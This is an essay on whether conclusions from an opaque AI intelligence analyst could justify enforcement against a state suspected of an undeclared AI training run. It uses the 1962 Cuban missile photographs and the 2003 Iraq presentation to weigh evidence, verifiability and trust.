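# Whether conclusions from an opaque AI intelligence analyst can justify enforcement against a state

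## What would an AI intelligence analyst conclude, and what would enforcement involve?

Agreements that limit weapons or other dangerous technology depend on checking whether their members comply. Members file declarations, admit inspectors, and monitor one another with their own satellites and other remote sensors, which treaties call national technical means. Intelligence agencies use the results to judge what other states are doing, and governments sometimes act on those judgments by demanding an inspection, imposing sanctions or, in rare cases, using force. Until recently, people made these judgments, but AI systems can now do part of that work. This raises the question of whether a government could act against another state on a conclusion that an AI system reached and that nobody can explain.

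Suppose a group of states has agreed to limit large AI training runs. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and it often takes months on many thousands of specialised chips. Each member must declare any run above an agreed size. State A operates an AI analyst, a system that combines satellite images, intercepted messages and trade records into a judgment about what a state is doing. The system outputs a 92% probability that state B is carrying out an undeclared run above the agreed size at a named site. State B, the accused, denies it, but state A, the accuser, wants to act on the conclusion. State C is allied with neither, and state A may need its vote or cooperation on trade.

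The 92% covers several claims at once. The site must hold a large number of AI chips. Those chips must be training a model rather than serving an existing one to millions of users, which may look much the same from above. The run must exceed the limit, and state B must have failed to declare it. Anyone can check the register for a declaration, and satellites can help with the number of chips, because buildings, power lines and cooling equipment are visible. What the chips are computing is much harder to observe. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI developer OpenAI, says that advances made inside a small data centre may be essentially impossible for an adversary to see from outside. That passage is about discoveries made with AI rather than training runs, and a very large run needs far more power than a small data centre. Even so, the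 AI analyst would have to infer from indirect signs that the chips are training a model.

Taken at face value, the figure also leaves an 8% chance that state B is innocent. If a government acted on every report of this strength, about one in twelve of the states it accused would be innocent.

### How agencies reach a judgment

*AI and expertise*, an article written for the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Decision-makers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations or look at its missiles themselves, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe these things and interpret them.

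Textbooks usually divide this work into a cycle of planning, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. In the case of state B, collection produces raw material such as an image of the site, an intercepted message or a customs record of a chip shipment. Synthesis connects these items, so that a shipment in March helps to explain a new power line in May. The analyst then makes a judgment that a training run is under way, which nobody has observed, and states how much confidence that judgment deserves.

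An AI analyst, like a human one, could draw a false conclusion from accurate observations. Jones (2026), in *Chief of Defence Intelligence speech at Cambridge Intelligence Seminar*, recalled that in the early 1980s KGB officers in London had to count the lights still on late in the evening at the British Ministry of Defence. The theory was that more lights meant a greater chance that officials were planning a strike on the Soviet Union. The officers may have counted correctly, but the theory was weak, and recounting the lights would not have exposed the flaw.

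Agencies also have conventions for wording their judgments. In the same speech Jones said "with some confidence" that Russia does not actively seek war with NATO, a phrase that The National's *UK spy chief sees European miscalculation as likeliest cause of conflict* (2026) highlighted. Confidence in this sense differs from probability. Under American analytic standards, for example, analysts should state how likely an event is (92% counts as "very likely") separately from how solid the basis for that estimate is. An AI analyst that returns only a percentage omits the second part. State A's 92% might rest on thirty independent signs or on a single message that state B planted.

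### What AI does in intelligence agencies now

Intelligence work first used machine learning near the collection stage. *The Incalculable Element* (Brown, 2024) describes using rudimentary machine learning to mine large volumes of sensor data and spot irregularities in overhead surveillance. Newer systems also help with synthesis. UA.News' *UK Royal Air Force uses AI for electronic warfare* reports that the British defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament about ASGARD DECIDE, an Army system that combines intelligence data, operational planning and target data to support commanders' decisions. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, proposes that teams of people and machines carry out collection, analysis and dissemination at the same time. This would probably leave fewer pauses for a person to read the product of one step before the next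 begins.

On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a speech that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that the AI wrote it without human involvement. Neither article gives the report's subject or makes clear whether a person reviewed it before it reached a reader. The announcement is therefore good evidence that AI can produce a finished report inside an agency, but much weaker evidence that it can reach a contested judgment about a hidden programme.

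Ellis described a limited role for the technology. According to Defense One, he said that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but will help them draft key judgments and compare drafts with the agency's standards. Key judgments state an intelligence report's conclusions, so helping to draft them is close to doing the analysts' thinking. He also expects CIA officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. According to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, he stressed that people will keep the important decisions. The agency's director, Ratcliffe (2026), took the same position that summer in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, saying that "only people can decide which path to follow."

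Less is public about allied services. In Britain, Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026) concludes that intelligence agencies "appear" to use AI to gather and make sense of vast amounts of data, and that the systems can "likely" map relationships and identify targets. The hedging is understandable, because the campaign group found that the agencies do this work almost entirely in secret.

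Even if people keep the decisions, as promised, ministers who receive a figure of 92% and no account of how the system reached it will largely be deciding whether to trust the system. In *Computer says, “war”*, an introduction to a collection of research on AI and decisions to go to war, Erskine and Miller (2026) expect many leaders to trust it too readily. They point to automation bias, the human tendency to accept and follow what computers produce, and argue that fluent language models make it worse because users mistake imitation for deliberation. They also say that AI already contributes indirectly to decisions about war because it is used to collect and analyse intelligence.

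### Source secrecy and reasoning opacity

State A may be unable to explain its conclusion for two different reasons. Source secrecy means that the owner of the evidence could show it but withholds it to protect how it was obtained. Reasoning opacity means that nobody, including the system's owner, can reliably explain how the inputs led to the conclusion.

Source secrecy can occur without an opaque analyst. Suppose state A has no AI analyst but has a recording of the site's director telling a colleague that the undeclared run began on Monday. Anyone who heard it would understand at once why state A believes the run took place. The recording would serve as an exhibit, an item that others can examine apart from the accuser's conclusion. State A withholds it only because playing it publicly would reveal to state B which telephone line is tapped. State A could still play it privately to an ally's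 intelligence chief.

To isolate reasoning opacity, suppose the AI analyst works entirely from commercial satellite images, published customs records and electricity prices. State A could share every file with anyone, but neither its analysts nor the engineers who built the system could explain how the AI got from those files to 92%. Pruet and colleagues treat it as an open technical question whether AI will infer protected information from unprotected information. They suggest that, in the extreme, AI might approximate what officials said in a private meeting, even if no one spied on it or leaked its contents.

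The original case of state B combines the two, because the intercepted messages are secret and the system's way of weighing them against the images and trade records is opaque. If state A showed the intercepts to an ally, the ally would know what went into the conclusion but not why the answer was 92% rather than 60%.

Pure reasoning opacity is probably rare, because a government may hesitate to reveal even which public material its analysts consulted. In November 2026 the press reported a breach of an unclassified system that CIA analysts used to research open sources. Security specialists quoted in IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026) warned that access to such a system could reveal gaps in intelligence collection, even though the underlying material was not secret.

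Human analysis also loses some of its reasoning. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that the finished document usually omits the alternative hypotheses an analyst considered and the source biases she weighed. The article argues that well-designed AI tools could improve this by helping analysts record each step in a log that others can audit. That argument is reasonable for analysts who use AI as a tool, but it is weaker when the system itself makes the judgment, because a language model's explanation may be fluent and wrong. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), also in *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that generative models produce many convincing but mistaken hypotheses, and that analysts may give their output too much weight because it sounds authoritative.

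### The ladder of enforcement

Enforcement is any measure that burdens the accused state or intrudes on it. The measures open to state A can be roughly ranked by severity, from a letter to an air strike.

The mildest enforcement step is a request for information. State A asks state B to account for the power use and chip deliveries at the site. If the AI analyst was wrong, B suffers some embarrassment and a few days of paperwork.

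A further step is a challenge inspection, which is an on-site inspection demanded because of a specific suspicion. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, gives its members a right to request one. Inspectors at the data centre could examine the chips and records of what they had been computing, which might show whether the suspicion was correct. But the state would have to let foreigners into a building that may hold commercial and military secrets, even if it had done nothing wrong. A guilty state might also halt the run or move it elsewhere before the inspectors arrived.

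Sanctions restrict trade or finance. State A might stop sales of AI chips to state B, but this will have little effect if state C keeps selling them. Governments can lift sanctions when an accusation proves false, though they rarely compensate anyone for the lost trade.

Sabotage damages the programme covertly. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Researchers discovered it in 2010. Because a saboteur acts in secret, it need not persuade anyone beforehand, and outsiders have little chance to catch a mistaken conclusion in time.

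Armed force is the most severe form of enforcement. Ratcliffe credits the CIA with the "flawless intelligence picture" behind the American strikes of June 2025 on Iranian nuclear facilities, which involved more than 120 aircraft. He is describing intelligence about how to carry out an attack: getting the aircraft in and out and delivering their weapons precisely. An agency can be excellent at that and still be mistaken about whether the target state has broken a rule.

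Milder enforcement steps, such as questioning State B or sending inspectors, do less harm and can also test the AI analyst's conclusion. B's answers and the inspectors' findings are new evidence that may clear B or confirm a violation. Bombing, by contrast, may destroy the records that would have shown whether the analyst was right.

A frightened government may still want to skip the milder enforcement steps. Pruet and colleagues compare two simple scenarios in which one state leads in AI and another is permanently behind. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the trailing state has little reason to attack. If AI quickly gives the leader a decisive advantage, the trailing state has a stronger incentive to disrupt its rival's programme before that happens. State A would be in a similar position if it believed that the hidden run was about to give B a lead it could not close, and it would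 then see weeks of negotiating access for inspectors as dangerous.

### Three senses of "justify"

When a government says that a conclusion justifies a measure, it may mean that it has good grounds to believe the conclusion, that the measure is lawful, or that it can get others to accept the measure, including allies, neutral states and possibly the accused state. A conclusion can meet any one of these standards without meeting the others.

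If the agreement lets any member demand a challenge inspection without offering proof, state A could lawfully demand one even if it thought there was only a 20% chance that state B had cheated. An air strike on the site, however, could be unlawful even if the AI analyst were superb and state A had every reason to believe it. The UN Charter prohibits force outside a few exceptions, and a breach of an agreement on AI training is not obviously one of them.

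States can also accept a false accusation or reject a true one. The United States persuaded many people that there were Soviet missile sites in Cuba when it showed photographs of them at the UN in 1962. Its 2003 presentation on Iraq's weapons also persuaded many people, but of something false. State B's accuser might have good grounds and a legal right to impose sanctions and still fail to win state C's support. C's ministers have seen only a percentage from a system that state A built and that they cannot check, and C's companies want to keep selling chips to B.

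## Why did the photographs of 1962 persuade?

On 25 October 1962 Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, showed the Security Council aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. The episode became a model for winning an international argument with intelligence. The Digital Journalist's *Cuban Missile Crisis 1962* notes that "Adlai Stevenson moment" became a name for any presentation of seemingly incontrovertible evidence. By then, however, the United States had already briefed its main allies, announced a naval blockade and begun to enforce it, so Stevenson's presentation cannot explain the support it already had.

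### The missing flights and the September estimate

The photographs almost came too late. On 29 August a U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane, found Soviet anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba of the type that shot down a U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960. The secretary of state, Dean Rusk, feared the uproar if another aircraft were lost, and on 10 September he and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, restricted the flights. *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005) describes the new schedule, in which two missions would stay over international waters and two would cross small parts of central and eastern Cuba. Bad weather then stretched the missions out over weeks. Recognisable missile equipment reached San Cristóbal, in the west of the island, on 17 or 18 September, but the Americans took no pictures there until the middle of October.

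On 19 September, during this gap, the American intelligence agencies issued a formal estimate that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put such missiles in Cuba. In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Brenner (2026) blames the error on reasoning from precedent, since the Soviets had never done anything like it before. He expects an AI system trained only on historical data to make the same kind of error.

John McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed with the estimate. He argued that the Soviet Union was behind in nuclear missiles and had a motive to catch up, and that the anti-aircraft missiles were there to stop American aircraft from seeing something. He was right that nuclear missiles were coming, although Holland notes that the Soviet planners meant the anti-aircraft batteries to defend the missile sites against air attack, not to block reconnaissance. Bundy heard the argument but did not change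 his mind. Although McCone ran the agency and his reasoning was transparent, he could not convince his own government without evidence he could show.

Reports from people in Cuba helped to decide where to take the photographs. A Cuban agent's report dated 7 September described secret work near San Cristóbal, and two refugees had seen large missiles heading west from Havana. CIA officers marked the area on a map and asked the Pentagon's intelligence agency to request a flight, because they feared that the White House would discount a request from the CIA. The reports were enough to put the area at the top of the list of targets, though they did not establish that there were missiles there. On 9 October Kennedy approved a single flight over western Cuba, which took 928 pictures in about six minutes on 14 October. Interpreters identified medium-range ballistic missiles the next afternoon, and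 Bundy told the president on the morning of 16 October.

### How allied leaders reacted

Kennedy and his advisers kept the discovery secret for almost a week while they chose a response. They settled on a "quarantine", a naval blockade limited to offensive weapons. Before Kennedy announced it on the evening of 22 October, American envoys, each accompanied by a CIA officer with the photographs, called on the leaders of Britain, France, West Germany and Canada. One of these officers was Sherman Kent, who chaired the CIA board responsible for the mistaken September estimate. Kent later assembled the officers' recollections for the CIA's journal in *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* (Kent, 1972). It is the closest account of these meetings, but it relies on CIA officers' descriptions of how well their own briefings went.

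Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, looked at the photographs for only a few seconds. He said that if the president was convinced, that was good enough for him. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, studied them closely but was not surprised, because he expected such behaviour from the Soviet Union.

The French president, Charles de Gaulle, accepted the American claim before he saw the photographs, but he then examined them. The well-known story that he waved them away because he trusted Kennedy's word is only partly right. Kent was in the room for the second half of the meeting and heard about the first half from Dean Acheson, the American envoy. De Gaulle told Acheson that he needed no evidence, since Kennedy would not have sent a man of such eminence to misinform him. When Acheson suggested that he might be interested anyway, de Gaulle bent over the prints, recognised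 the symbol for anti-aircraft sites on the map, and twice picked up a reading glass to examine Soviet aircraft. In another version, which Kent also quotes, de Gaulle said that a great government does not act without evidence. If so, he was relying on the evidence as well, because he assumed that it existed.

The Canadian prime minister, John Diefenbaker, was less certain. Before seeing the photographs, he wrote himself a note about how to present proof to the UN. Kent believes that the pictures removed his doubts. Yet after the briefing that evening, Diefenbaker proposed in parliament that a group of non-aligned states inspect the sites. The next day he explained that he had not meant to question the American account, but wanted a plan ready in case the Soviet Union denied it. Even an ally who believed the photographs could see that other states might want more proof.

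The ambassadors on NATO's council saw no photographs. Acheson read them a statement and Kent passed round a map of the missiles' range. None of their questions suggested doubt.

### Enforcement before public proof

The public learned of the enforcement before it saw the evidence, as the dates in Catterall's *Modifying "a very dangerous message"* (2014) show. Kennedy announced the quarantine on 22 October. He waited for the Organization of American States, the regional body for the Americas, to support it on 23 October, and signed the order that evening. The quarantine took effect on 24 October, a day before Stevenson displayed the photographs.

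The British press was sceptical at first, and some newspapers brought up earlier American intelligence failures over Cuba. Macmillan's private secretary warned that a strong government statement would be badly received without incontrovertible proof. In response Chester Cooper, the CIA officer in London, released copies of the photographs on 23 October with the locations removed. They appeared on British television that night, before the American press had them.

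Hugh Gaitskell, the leader of the British opposition, had suspected that Kennedy was passing off anti-aircraft missiles as offensive weapons. He admitted that he had been wrong after Cooper showed him the photographs in private. His change of mind is better evidence of the pictures' effect than Macmillan's reaction, because Gaitskell had doubted the claim.

### Neutral delegations, U Thant and Zorin

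Some forty non-aligned countries met at the UN on the evening of 23 October to draft an alternative to the American resolution. Britain's UN ambassador, Sir Patrick Dean, thought the United States needed to release its photographs to strengthen its case with these countries. In a draft, Ghana and the United Arab Republic (Egypt) asked the acting secretary-general, U Thant, to confer with the parties. The British foreign secretary, Lord Home, objected that the draft would end the quarantine while leaving the missiles in place.

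U Thant already knew about the missiles. His military adviser had told him on 20 October, and Stevenson briefed him the next day. On 24 October he appealed to both powers to suspend arms shipments and the quarantine for two to three weeks. Under American pressure he also asked Cuba to stop work on the sites, a request that made sense only if the sites existed. He wanted to prevent a war. Macmillan called the appeal "very dangerous" because it included no way to verify that the missiles would be removed.

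The Security Council met again on the afternoon of 25 October. Dorn and Pauk (2009), in *Unsung Mediator*, report that Kennedy told Stevenson to keep his tone moderate while the Americans waited for the Soviet reply to U Thant. Once U Thant reported that Khrushchev had answered favourably, Stevenson had permission to press harder.

The Soviet ambassador, Valerian Zorin, told the Security Council that the United States had only "false evidence", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*. Stevenson asked him to say, yes or no, whether the Soviet Union had placed medium- and intermediate-range missiles in Cuba. Zorin replied that he was not in an American courtroom and would answer in due course.

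Stevenson's aides then set up an easel. *UN Security Council Address on Soviet Missiles in Cuba* (Stevenson, 1962) shows how carefully the Americans had arranged the exhibits. The first combined a map with three photographs of one area near San Cristóbal. The earliest photograph, from late August, showed open countryside. The second, from the week before the address, showed a few tents and vehicles and some new roads. The third, taken a day later, showed seven missile trailers and four launchers. Stevenson said the missiles were identical to ones the Soviet Union had displayed in Moscow parades. A second set of photographs showed concrete launch pads for longer-range missiles near Guanajay. He acknowledged that this site was unfinished and that no warheads were visible.

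Zorin questioned the authenticity of the photographs and pointed to a statement by Tass, the Soviet news agency, that the Soviet Union did not need to place missiles in Cuba. Stevenson answered that the issue was whether it had.

The Council never voted on the competing resolutions, so it is difficult to say how many neutral delegations the display convinced. Catterall argues that the display focused the crisis on the existence of the missiles. He also finds that non-aligned states voted with the Soviet Union more often during that session of the General Assembly, and that neutral countries often saw Khrushchev as the peacemaker afterwards. Some neutral countries probably accepted the photographs but disliked the American response.

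### What the pictures could not do alone

Most of the people who looked at the photographs could not see a missile site in them. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, wrote that "I, for one, had to take their word for it", meaning the CIA's interpreters. In the same passage of *Thirteen Days*, his posthumous 1969 memoir of the crisis, he says he saw only what looked like a field cleared for a farm or the basement of a house (PhotoQuotations' *Robert Kennedy* reproduces the passage). He says that virtually everyone at the meeting had the same reaction, and that a few days later the president thought the site looked like a football field.

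Catterall calls the memoir misleading and says that Kennedy's speechwriter Theodore Sorensen ghost-wrote it, but Kent supports it on this point. He writes that viewers could recognise aircraft and the star-shaped layout of the anti-aircraft sites, but had to take the ballistic missiles almost entirely on faith. Newspaper readers saw poor copies in which even an expert might have struggled to recognise anything.

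The pictures also left important facts unsettled. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Photographs That Prevented World War III*, Kennedy repeatedly asked where the nuclear warheads were, and the CIA never gave him a definite answer. Its interpreters eventually, and wrongly, settled on a facility near the port of Mariel. American officials estimated that Cuba had about 5,000 Soviet military personnel, but Catterall cites a later history by Sergo Mikoyan that gives 42,000. Stevenson told the Council that there were "several thousand". He showed no exhibit for this figure, which was much less accurate than the claims about launch sites that his exhibits supported.

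### The photograph of April 1961

Stevenson had shown the UN a photograph about Cuba before, and it had misled him as well as his audience. On 15 April 1961, two days before the American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs, bombers attacked Cuban airfields. Another bomber landed in Florida, where the pilot claimed to have defected from Fidel Castro's air force. Stevenson held up a picture of the aircraft and pointed to its Cuban markings as proof that Castro's own pilots had carried out the raid.

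The CIA had staged this. Air & Space Forces Magazine explains that the agency gave the exiles B-26 bombers mainly because Castro had them too, and that the aircraft carried Cuban colours so that people might mistake them for his. Stevenson did not know. Hazlitt's *One of the Most Ridiculous Things That Has Ever Occurred* says that a CIA officer had given him only a sketchy briefing a week earlier and had not mentioned an invasion. The story collapsed within a day. The aircraft in Florida had a solid metal nose instead of the clear plastic nose of Castro's B-26s. *Adlai Stevenson*, an online account of the affair, reports that Stevenson was enraged to learn he had repeated a cover story.

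The image was a genuine photograph of a real aircraft with real paint, but Stevenson's identification of the aircraft was false. In 1962 his audience again depended on an American explanation of a picture, and now had good reason to distrust him. The damage is hard to measure. The French newspaper *Le Monde* observed on 23 October that American intelligence services sometimes make mistakes, and Zorin could dismiss the new photographs as another fabrication. Kent does not report that any allied leader raised the earlier picture.

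### What made the exhibit work

The photographs of 1962 gave outsiders several ways to discover an American mistake or lie. First, the film existed apart from the interpreters' conclusion, so another team could study the same negatives without knowing how the interpreters had reached it. If an opaque AI system had been the first to spot the missiles, people could have checked its answer against the film too. State A's claim would be harder to check, because no photograph would show what state B's chips were computing.

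Other states' experts could also examine the pictures. Stevenson invited delegates to study them in another room, with an aide to explain the details. It is unclear how many brought their own experts. The Americans had briefed several British intelligence officials on 19 October, and observations by the British embassy in Havana later supported the American account of continuing work. But secrecy limited this checking. Catterall writes that the British did not receive the locations of the sites until 27 October, although Stevenson had named two of the areas at the UN two days earlier.

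New flights could repeat the observation. Kennedy authorised unrestricted U-2 flights on 16 October, and low-altitude flights followed on 23 October. A wrong identification would have become harder to sustain as the pictures accumulated, because a real missile site changes in predictable ways during construction. American flights later recorded the dismantling of the sites. The Iraq presentation of 2003 relied much more on intercepts and informants' reports, which outsiders could not collect for themselves.

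An inspection could have refuted the American claim. Stevenson challenged the Soviet Union to ask Cuba to admit a UN team and offered to direct the team to the sites. This offer would have been a considerable risk for a government that had invented the missiles, though a smaller one if it expected a refusal. Rusk privately doubted that the other side would welcome inspectors, and Castro did refuse. The offer therefore supports the claim, but less strongly than an inspection would have.

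Finally, the conduct of the accused states supported the accusation. André Fontaine, the *Le Monde* writer who had questioned the evidence, told Kent that he would believe the pictures came from Cuba because Castro had publicly complained about American aircraft in Cuban airspace. Castro's complaint settled where the pictures came from, though not whether the objects in them were missiles. The origin of a picture is harder to settle now that software can produce convincing forgeries. The decisive confirmation came on 28 October, when Khrushchev agreed to dismantle and remove the weapons. In November, Soviet ships let American warships come close enough to see the missiles on their way home. These events explain why hardly anyone disputes the claim today, but they happened too late to explain why governments believed it on 22 October.

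### Did loyalty and restraint do most of the persuading?

Kent himself doubted that the photographs had convinced the allied leaders. He thought Macmillan and de Gaulle were judging the credibility of the envoys and, above all, of Kennedy. The NATO meeting supports his view, since the council accepted the story without seeing any pictures. Holland argues that American restraint in the face of Soviet deception quickly won over allied and world opinion.

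Loyalty had limits, though, in the weeks before the crisis. In late September a British minister wrote that nobody would insult the United States by thinking that Cuba was a military threat to it. Macmillan told Home that there was no reason to help the Americans over Cuba, and Britain declined to join their trade embargo. On 18 October Kennedy remarked that the allies thought his country "slightly demented" on the subject. The alliance was just as strong in September as in October, but in October the United States made a specific claim and said that it had photographs to prove it. Allied leaders could accept the claim without studying the evidence partly because a false claim of that kind would have been easy to expose.

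Loyalty also cannot explain the reactions of Gaitskell or the British press, who were suspicious at first. Trust was probably enough for the heads of allied governments, while the photographs mattered more to people who did not already trust Washington and to leaders who had to answer to them. State A could perhaps count on its allies in a similar way. State C would be closer to the position of the non-aligned delegations, with much less to examine.

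The effect of restraint is harder to separate from that of the evidence, because the United States never used the same photographs to justify a harsher measure. The quarantine stopped certain cargoes, had killed nobody when Kennedy announced it, and could be lifted as soon as the dispute ended. David Ormsby-Gore, the British ambassador in Washington, agreed with Kennedy that world opinion would accept it more readily than air strikes. If Kennedy had bombed the sites on 22 October, the allies would have had the same photographs, but they would have been judging an attack that had already killed Soviet soldiers and might provoke retaliation against Berlin.

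## Why did the Iraq presentation of 2003 fail, and how did it differ from 1962?

On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and trying to build a nuclear bomb. He showed satellite images, played intercepted conversations and described informants' reports. American-led forces invaded Iraq six weeks later and found no such weapons. The presentation failed in two ways: its main claims were false, and it did not persuade the Council to authorise a war.

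UN inspectors were already in Iraq when Powell spoke. In November 2002 the UN Security Council had given Iraq a last chance to prove that it had disarmed. Hans Blix led the search for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and Mohamed ElBaradei's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled nuclear questions. Powell relied mainly on American intelligence, which the US agencies had summarised in a joint estimate in October 2002. *Case Study* (2005), published by a presidential commission, reconstructs how the agencies reached that estimate. Readers can compare its account with Powell's words in the verbatim record of the Council's *4701st meeting* (2003).

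### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and obtained samples from a shipment seized abroad. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted the tubes as rotors for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for a bomb.

Powell admitted to the Council that while most American experts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, others, and the Iraqis, thought they were for rockets. He did not say that the doubters included the Department of Energy, which had the government's leading nuclear experts. He argued that Iraq had specified the tubes' dimensions more precisely than a rocket required and that the latest batch had a protective coating, and he suggested that nobody would take such trouble over something that would soon blow up.

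The Energy Department's analysts thought the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick for a good centrifuge. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such centrifuges to make material for one bomb a year. But the tubes exactly matched the size and material of a rocket Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The two main rocket analysts at the Army centre that advised the CIA did not know that rocket's dimensions. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket Iraq had copied, but the agency refused because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges.

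The State Department's intelligence bureau had also warned Powell directly. The Intercept's *Lie After Lie* (2018) quotes a memo of 3 February in which the bureau told him that a comparable American rocket used the same aluminium and had similar tolerances. Two days later he still told the Council that the tubes far exceeded American requirements for comparable rockets.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, found no evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges. Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications partly to make their rockets more accurate and partly because they feared their superiors. Corrosion had caused misfires, which could explain why the tubes were coated. It remained unclear why Iraq sought high-specification tubes abroad while accepting lower-quality local ones for the same rockets. Even so, the match with a known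 rocket should have counted for more.

The tubes were good exhibits because anyone who had one could measure it. The CIA wrongly inferred what Iraq would do with them. State A would face a similar difficulty in inferring what state B would do with its chips.

### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

Powell said that Iraq had at least seven mobile factories for biological weapons, mounted on trucks and railway cars. His main source was an Iraqi chemical engineer who claimed to have supervised one and to have been there when an accident killed twelve technicians. Powell cited three other sources in support. He had no photograph of a factory, so he showed the Council drawings based on the sources' descriptions and said, "We know what the fermentors look like." Although the drawings looked like exhibits, they added no evidence to the informants' accounts.

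The engineer is now known by his code name, Curveball. Robert Kelley, a senior IAEA inspector in Iraq before the invasion, writes in SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* that Germany had granted him asylum and that its intelligence service doubted him. The Germans questioned him and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports without trying to establish whether he was reliable. They refused the Americans direct access to him, partly on the grounds that he spoke no English. An American official who met him in May 2000 found that he appeared to have a hangover and spoke English very well.

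Physical evidence also counted against his story. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that he said the trailers used. American analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

In the autumn of 2002 a representative of the German service told a CIA division chief that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator. According to the commission, the CIA held a heated meeting about him that December. An officer from the division argued that nobody had properly checked him. A weapons analyst replied that his reports were detailed, technically accurate and corroborated, and she won the argument. On 27 January the CIA's station in Germany warned headquarters that nobody had been able to verify his information. The division chief says he also warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, shortly before the speech. McLaughlin does not remember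 this and says he would never have let such material through. Whichever account is right, the doubts did not reach Powell.

The corroboration was much weaker than it sounded, because the case depended almost entirely on one of the four sources the Council heard about. Each of the other three had provided a single report on the mobile factories. American officials had judged one of the three a fabricator in 2002, but nobody had withdrawn his report, so it stayed in circulation. Another took back his story after the war.

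In spring 2003 coalition forces captured two trailers in Iraq. Curveball looked at photographs of them and identified components like those he had described, which seemed to confirm his account. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004.

### A recording and a water truck

Powell also played a recording of two Iraqi officers from 30 January. In the translation on the screen, one told the other to "inspect the scrap areas and the abandoned areas" for forbidden ammunition. When Powell repeated the conversation, he said the order was to "clear out all of the areas" and make sure nothing was there. The UN record prints both versions on the same page.

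Inspectors had found twelve empty chemical warheads two weeks earlier, and Iraq had promised to look for more, so the recorded order to inspect old ammunition dumps could have been an attempt to comply. The Iraq Survey Group later learned that Iraqi commanders had been told to certify that their units held no banned weapons. But the officer on the recording also asked for the message to be destroyed, which sounds like concealment. The recording was ambiguous, and Powell's paraphrase made it sound much more incriminating. The Intercept accuses him of deliberately fabricating evidence, citing the journalist Bob Woodward's account that Powell chose to add his own interpretation. That account shows that Powell changed the wording intentionally, but not that he believed his interpretation was false.

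The satellite images raised a similar problem. Powell showed munitions bunkers at Taji, near Baghdad, and called a security building and a decontamination truck "sure signs" of chemical weapons. A later image showed the truck gone and UN vehicles arriving, and he concluded that Iraq had cleaned the site before the inspection. State Department analysts had warned him that the vehicle was a water truck with legitimate uses. They thought Iraq might be telling the truth when it said it was holding an exercise with conventional explosives, where a fire-safety truck would be normal.

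Powell told the Council that such images were hard for him to interpret, much as Robert Kennedy had found in 1962. But the experts in 1962 identified missile equipment in the photographs. Nobody could see a chemical shell in the images of Taji, and the experts inferred what was inside the bunkers from a truck outside.

### The 38 objections

The speech went through a serious review before Powell delivered it. He and his aides spent several days at CIA headquarters arguing over the text. In a memo of 31 January (The Intercept dates it to the 29th), State Department analysts objected to 38 claims in the draft, and the drafters removed or altered 28 of them. These figures come from the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), as summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *Flaws Cited in Powell's U.N. Speech on Iraq*.

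The analysts graded claims on a five-star scale and called many of them "weak". Powell's team dropped a photograph of marks on an Iraqi's arm that was supposed to prove Iraq had experimented on people. Powell kept the general accusation, along with the Taji truck and a story that Iraqi agents were driving secret files around in cars, which the analysts considered highly questionable.

The State Department's analysts did not challenge the claim about mobile laboratories. According to the Los Angeles Times, the department did not know that a government colleague who had met Curveball, the source of the claim, considered him unreliable. The analysts could criticise the reading of a satellite image because they had the image and knew the argument. They could not challenge Curveball's account in the same way because the people who doubted him worked in another agency, so secrecy about the source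 misled the accuser's own government.

### What the commission blamed

The commission found that the October estimate was wrong about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and about Iraq's drones. The agencies were right that some Iraqi missiles exceeded the permitted range. The commission blamed poor collection, inadequate checking of sources, and analysis that started from assumptions and fitted the evidence to them.

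The original suspicion was reasonable. Iraq had used chemical weapons, and after the Gulf War of 1991 the agencies discovered that they had badly underestimated its nuclear programme. Analysts were determined not to be fooled again and began to require proof that Iraq did not have weapons. By then almost no evidence could have changed their minds. If a search found nothing, they took this as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things, and when Iraq explained that the tubes were for rockets, they called the explanation a cover story.

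The commission also criticised the agencies for not telling policymakers how little evidence they had. It found no sign that political pressure had altered their judgments, though it had no authority to investigate how politicians had used those judgments. Some evidence suggests that pressure worked more subtly. An Energy Department analyst told the commission that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. Kelley recalls a contact at the American mission in Vienna advising him to give up reporting the inspectors' findings, because Washington did not want to hear them.

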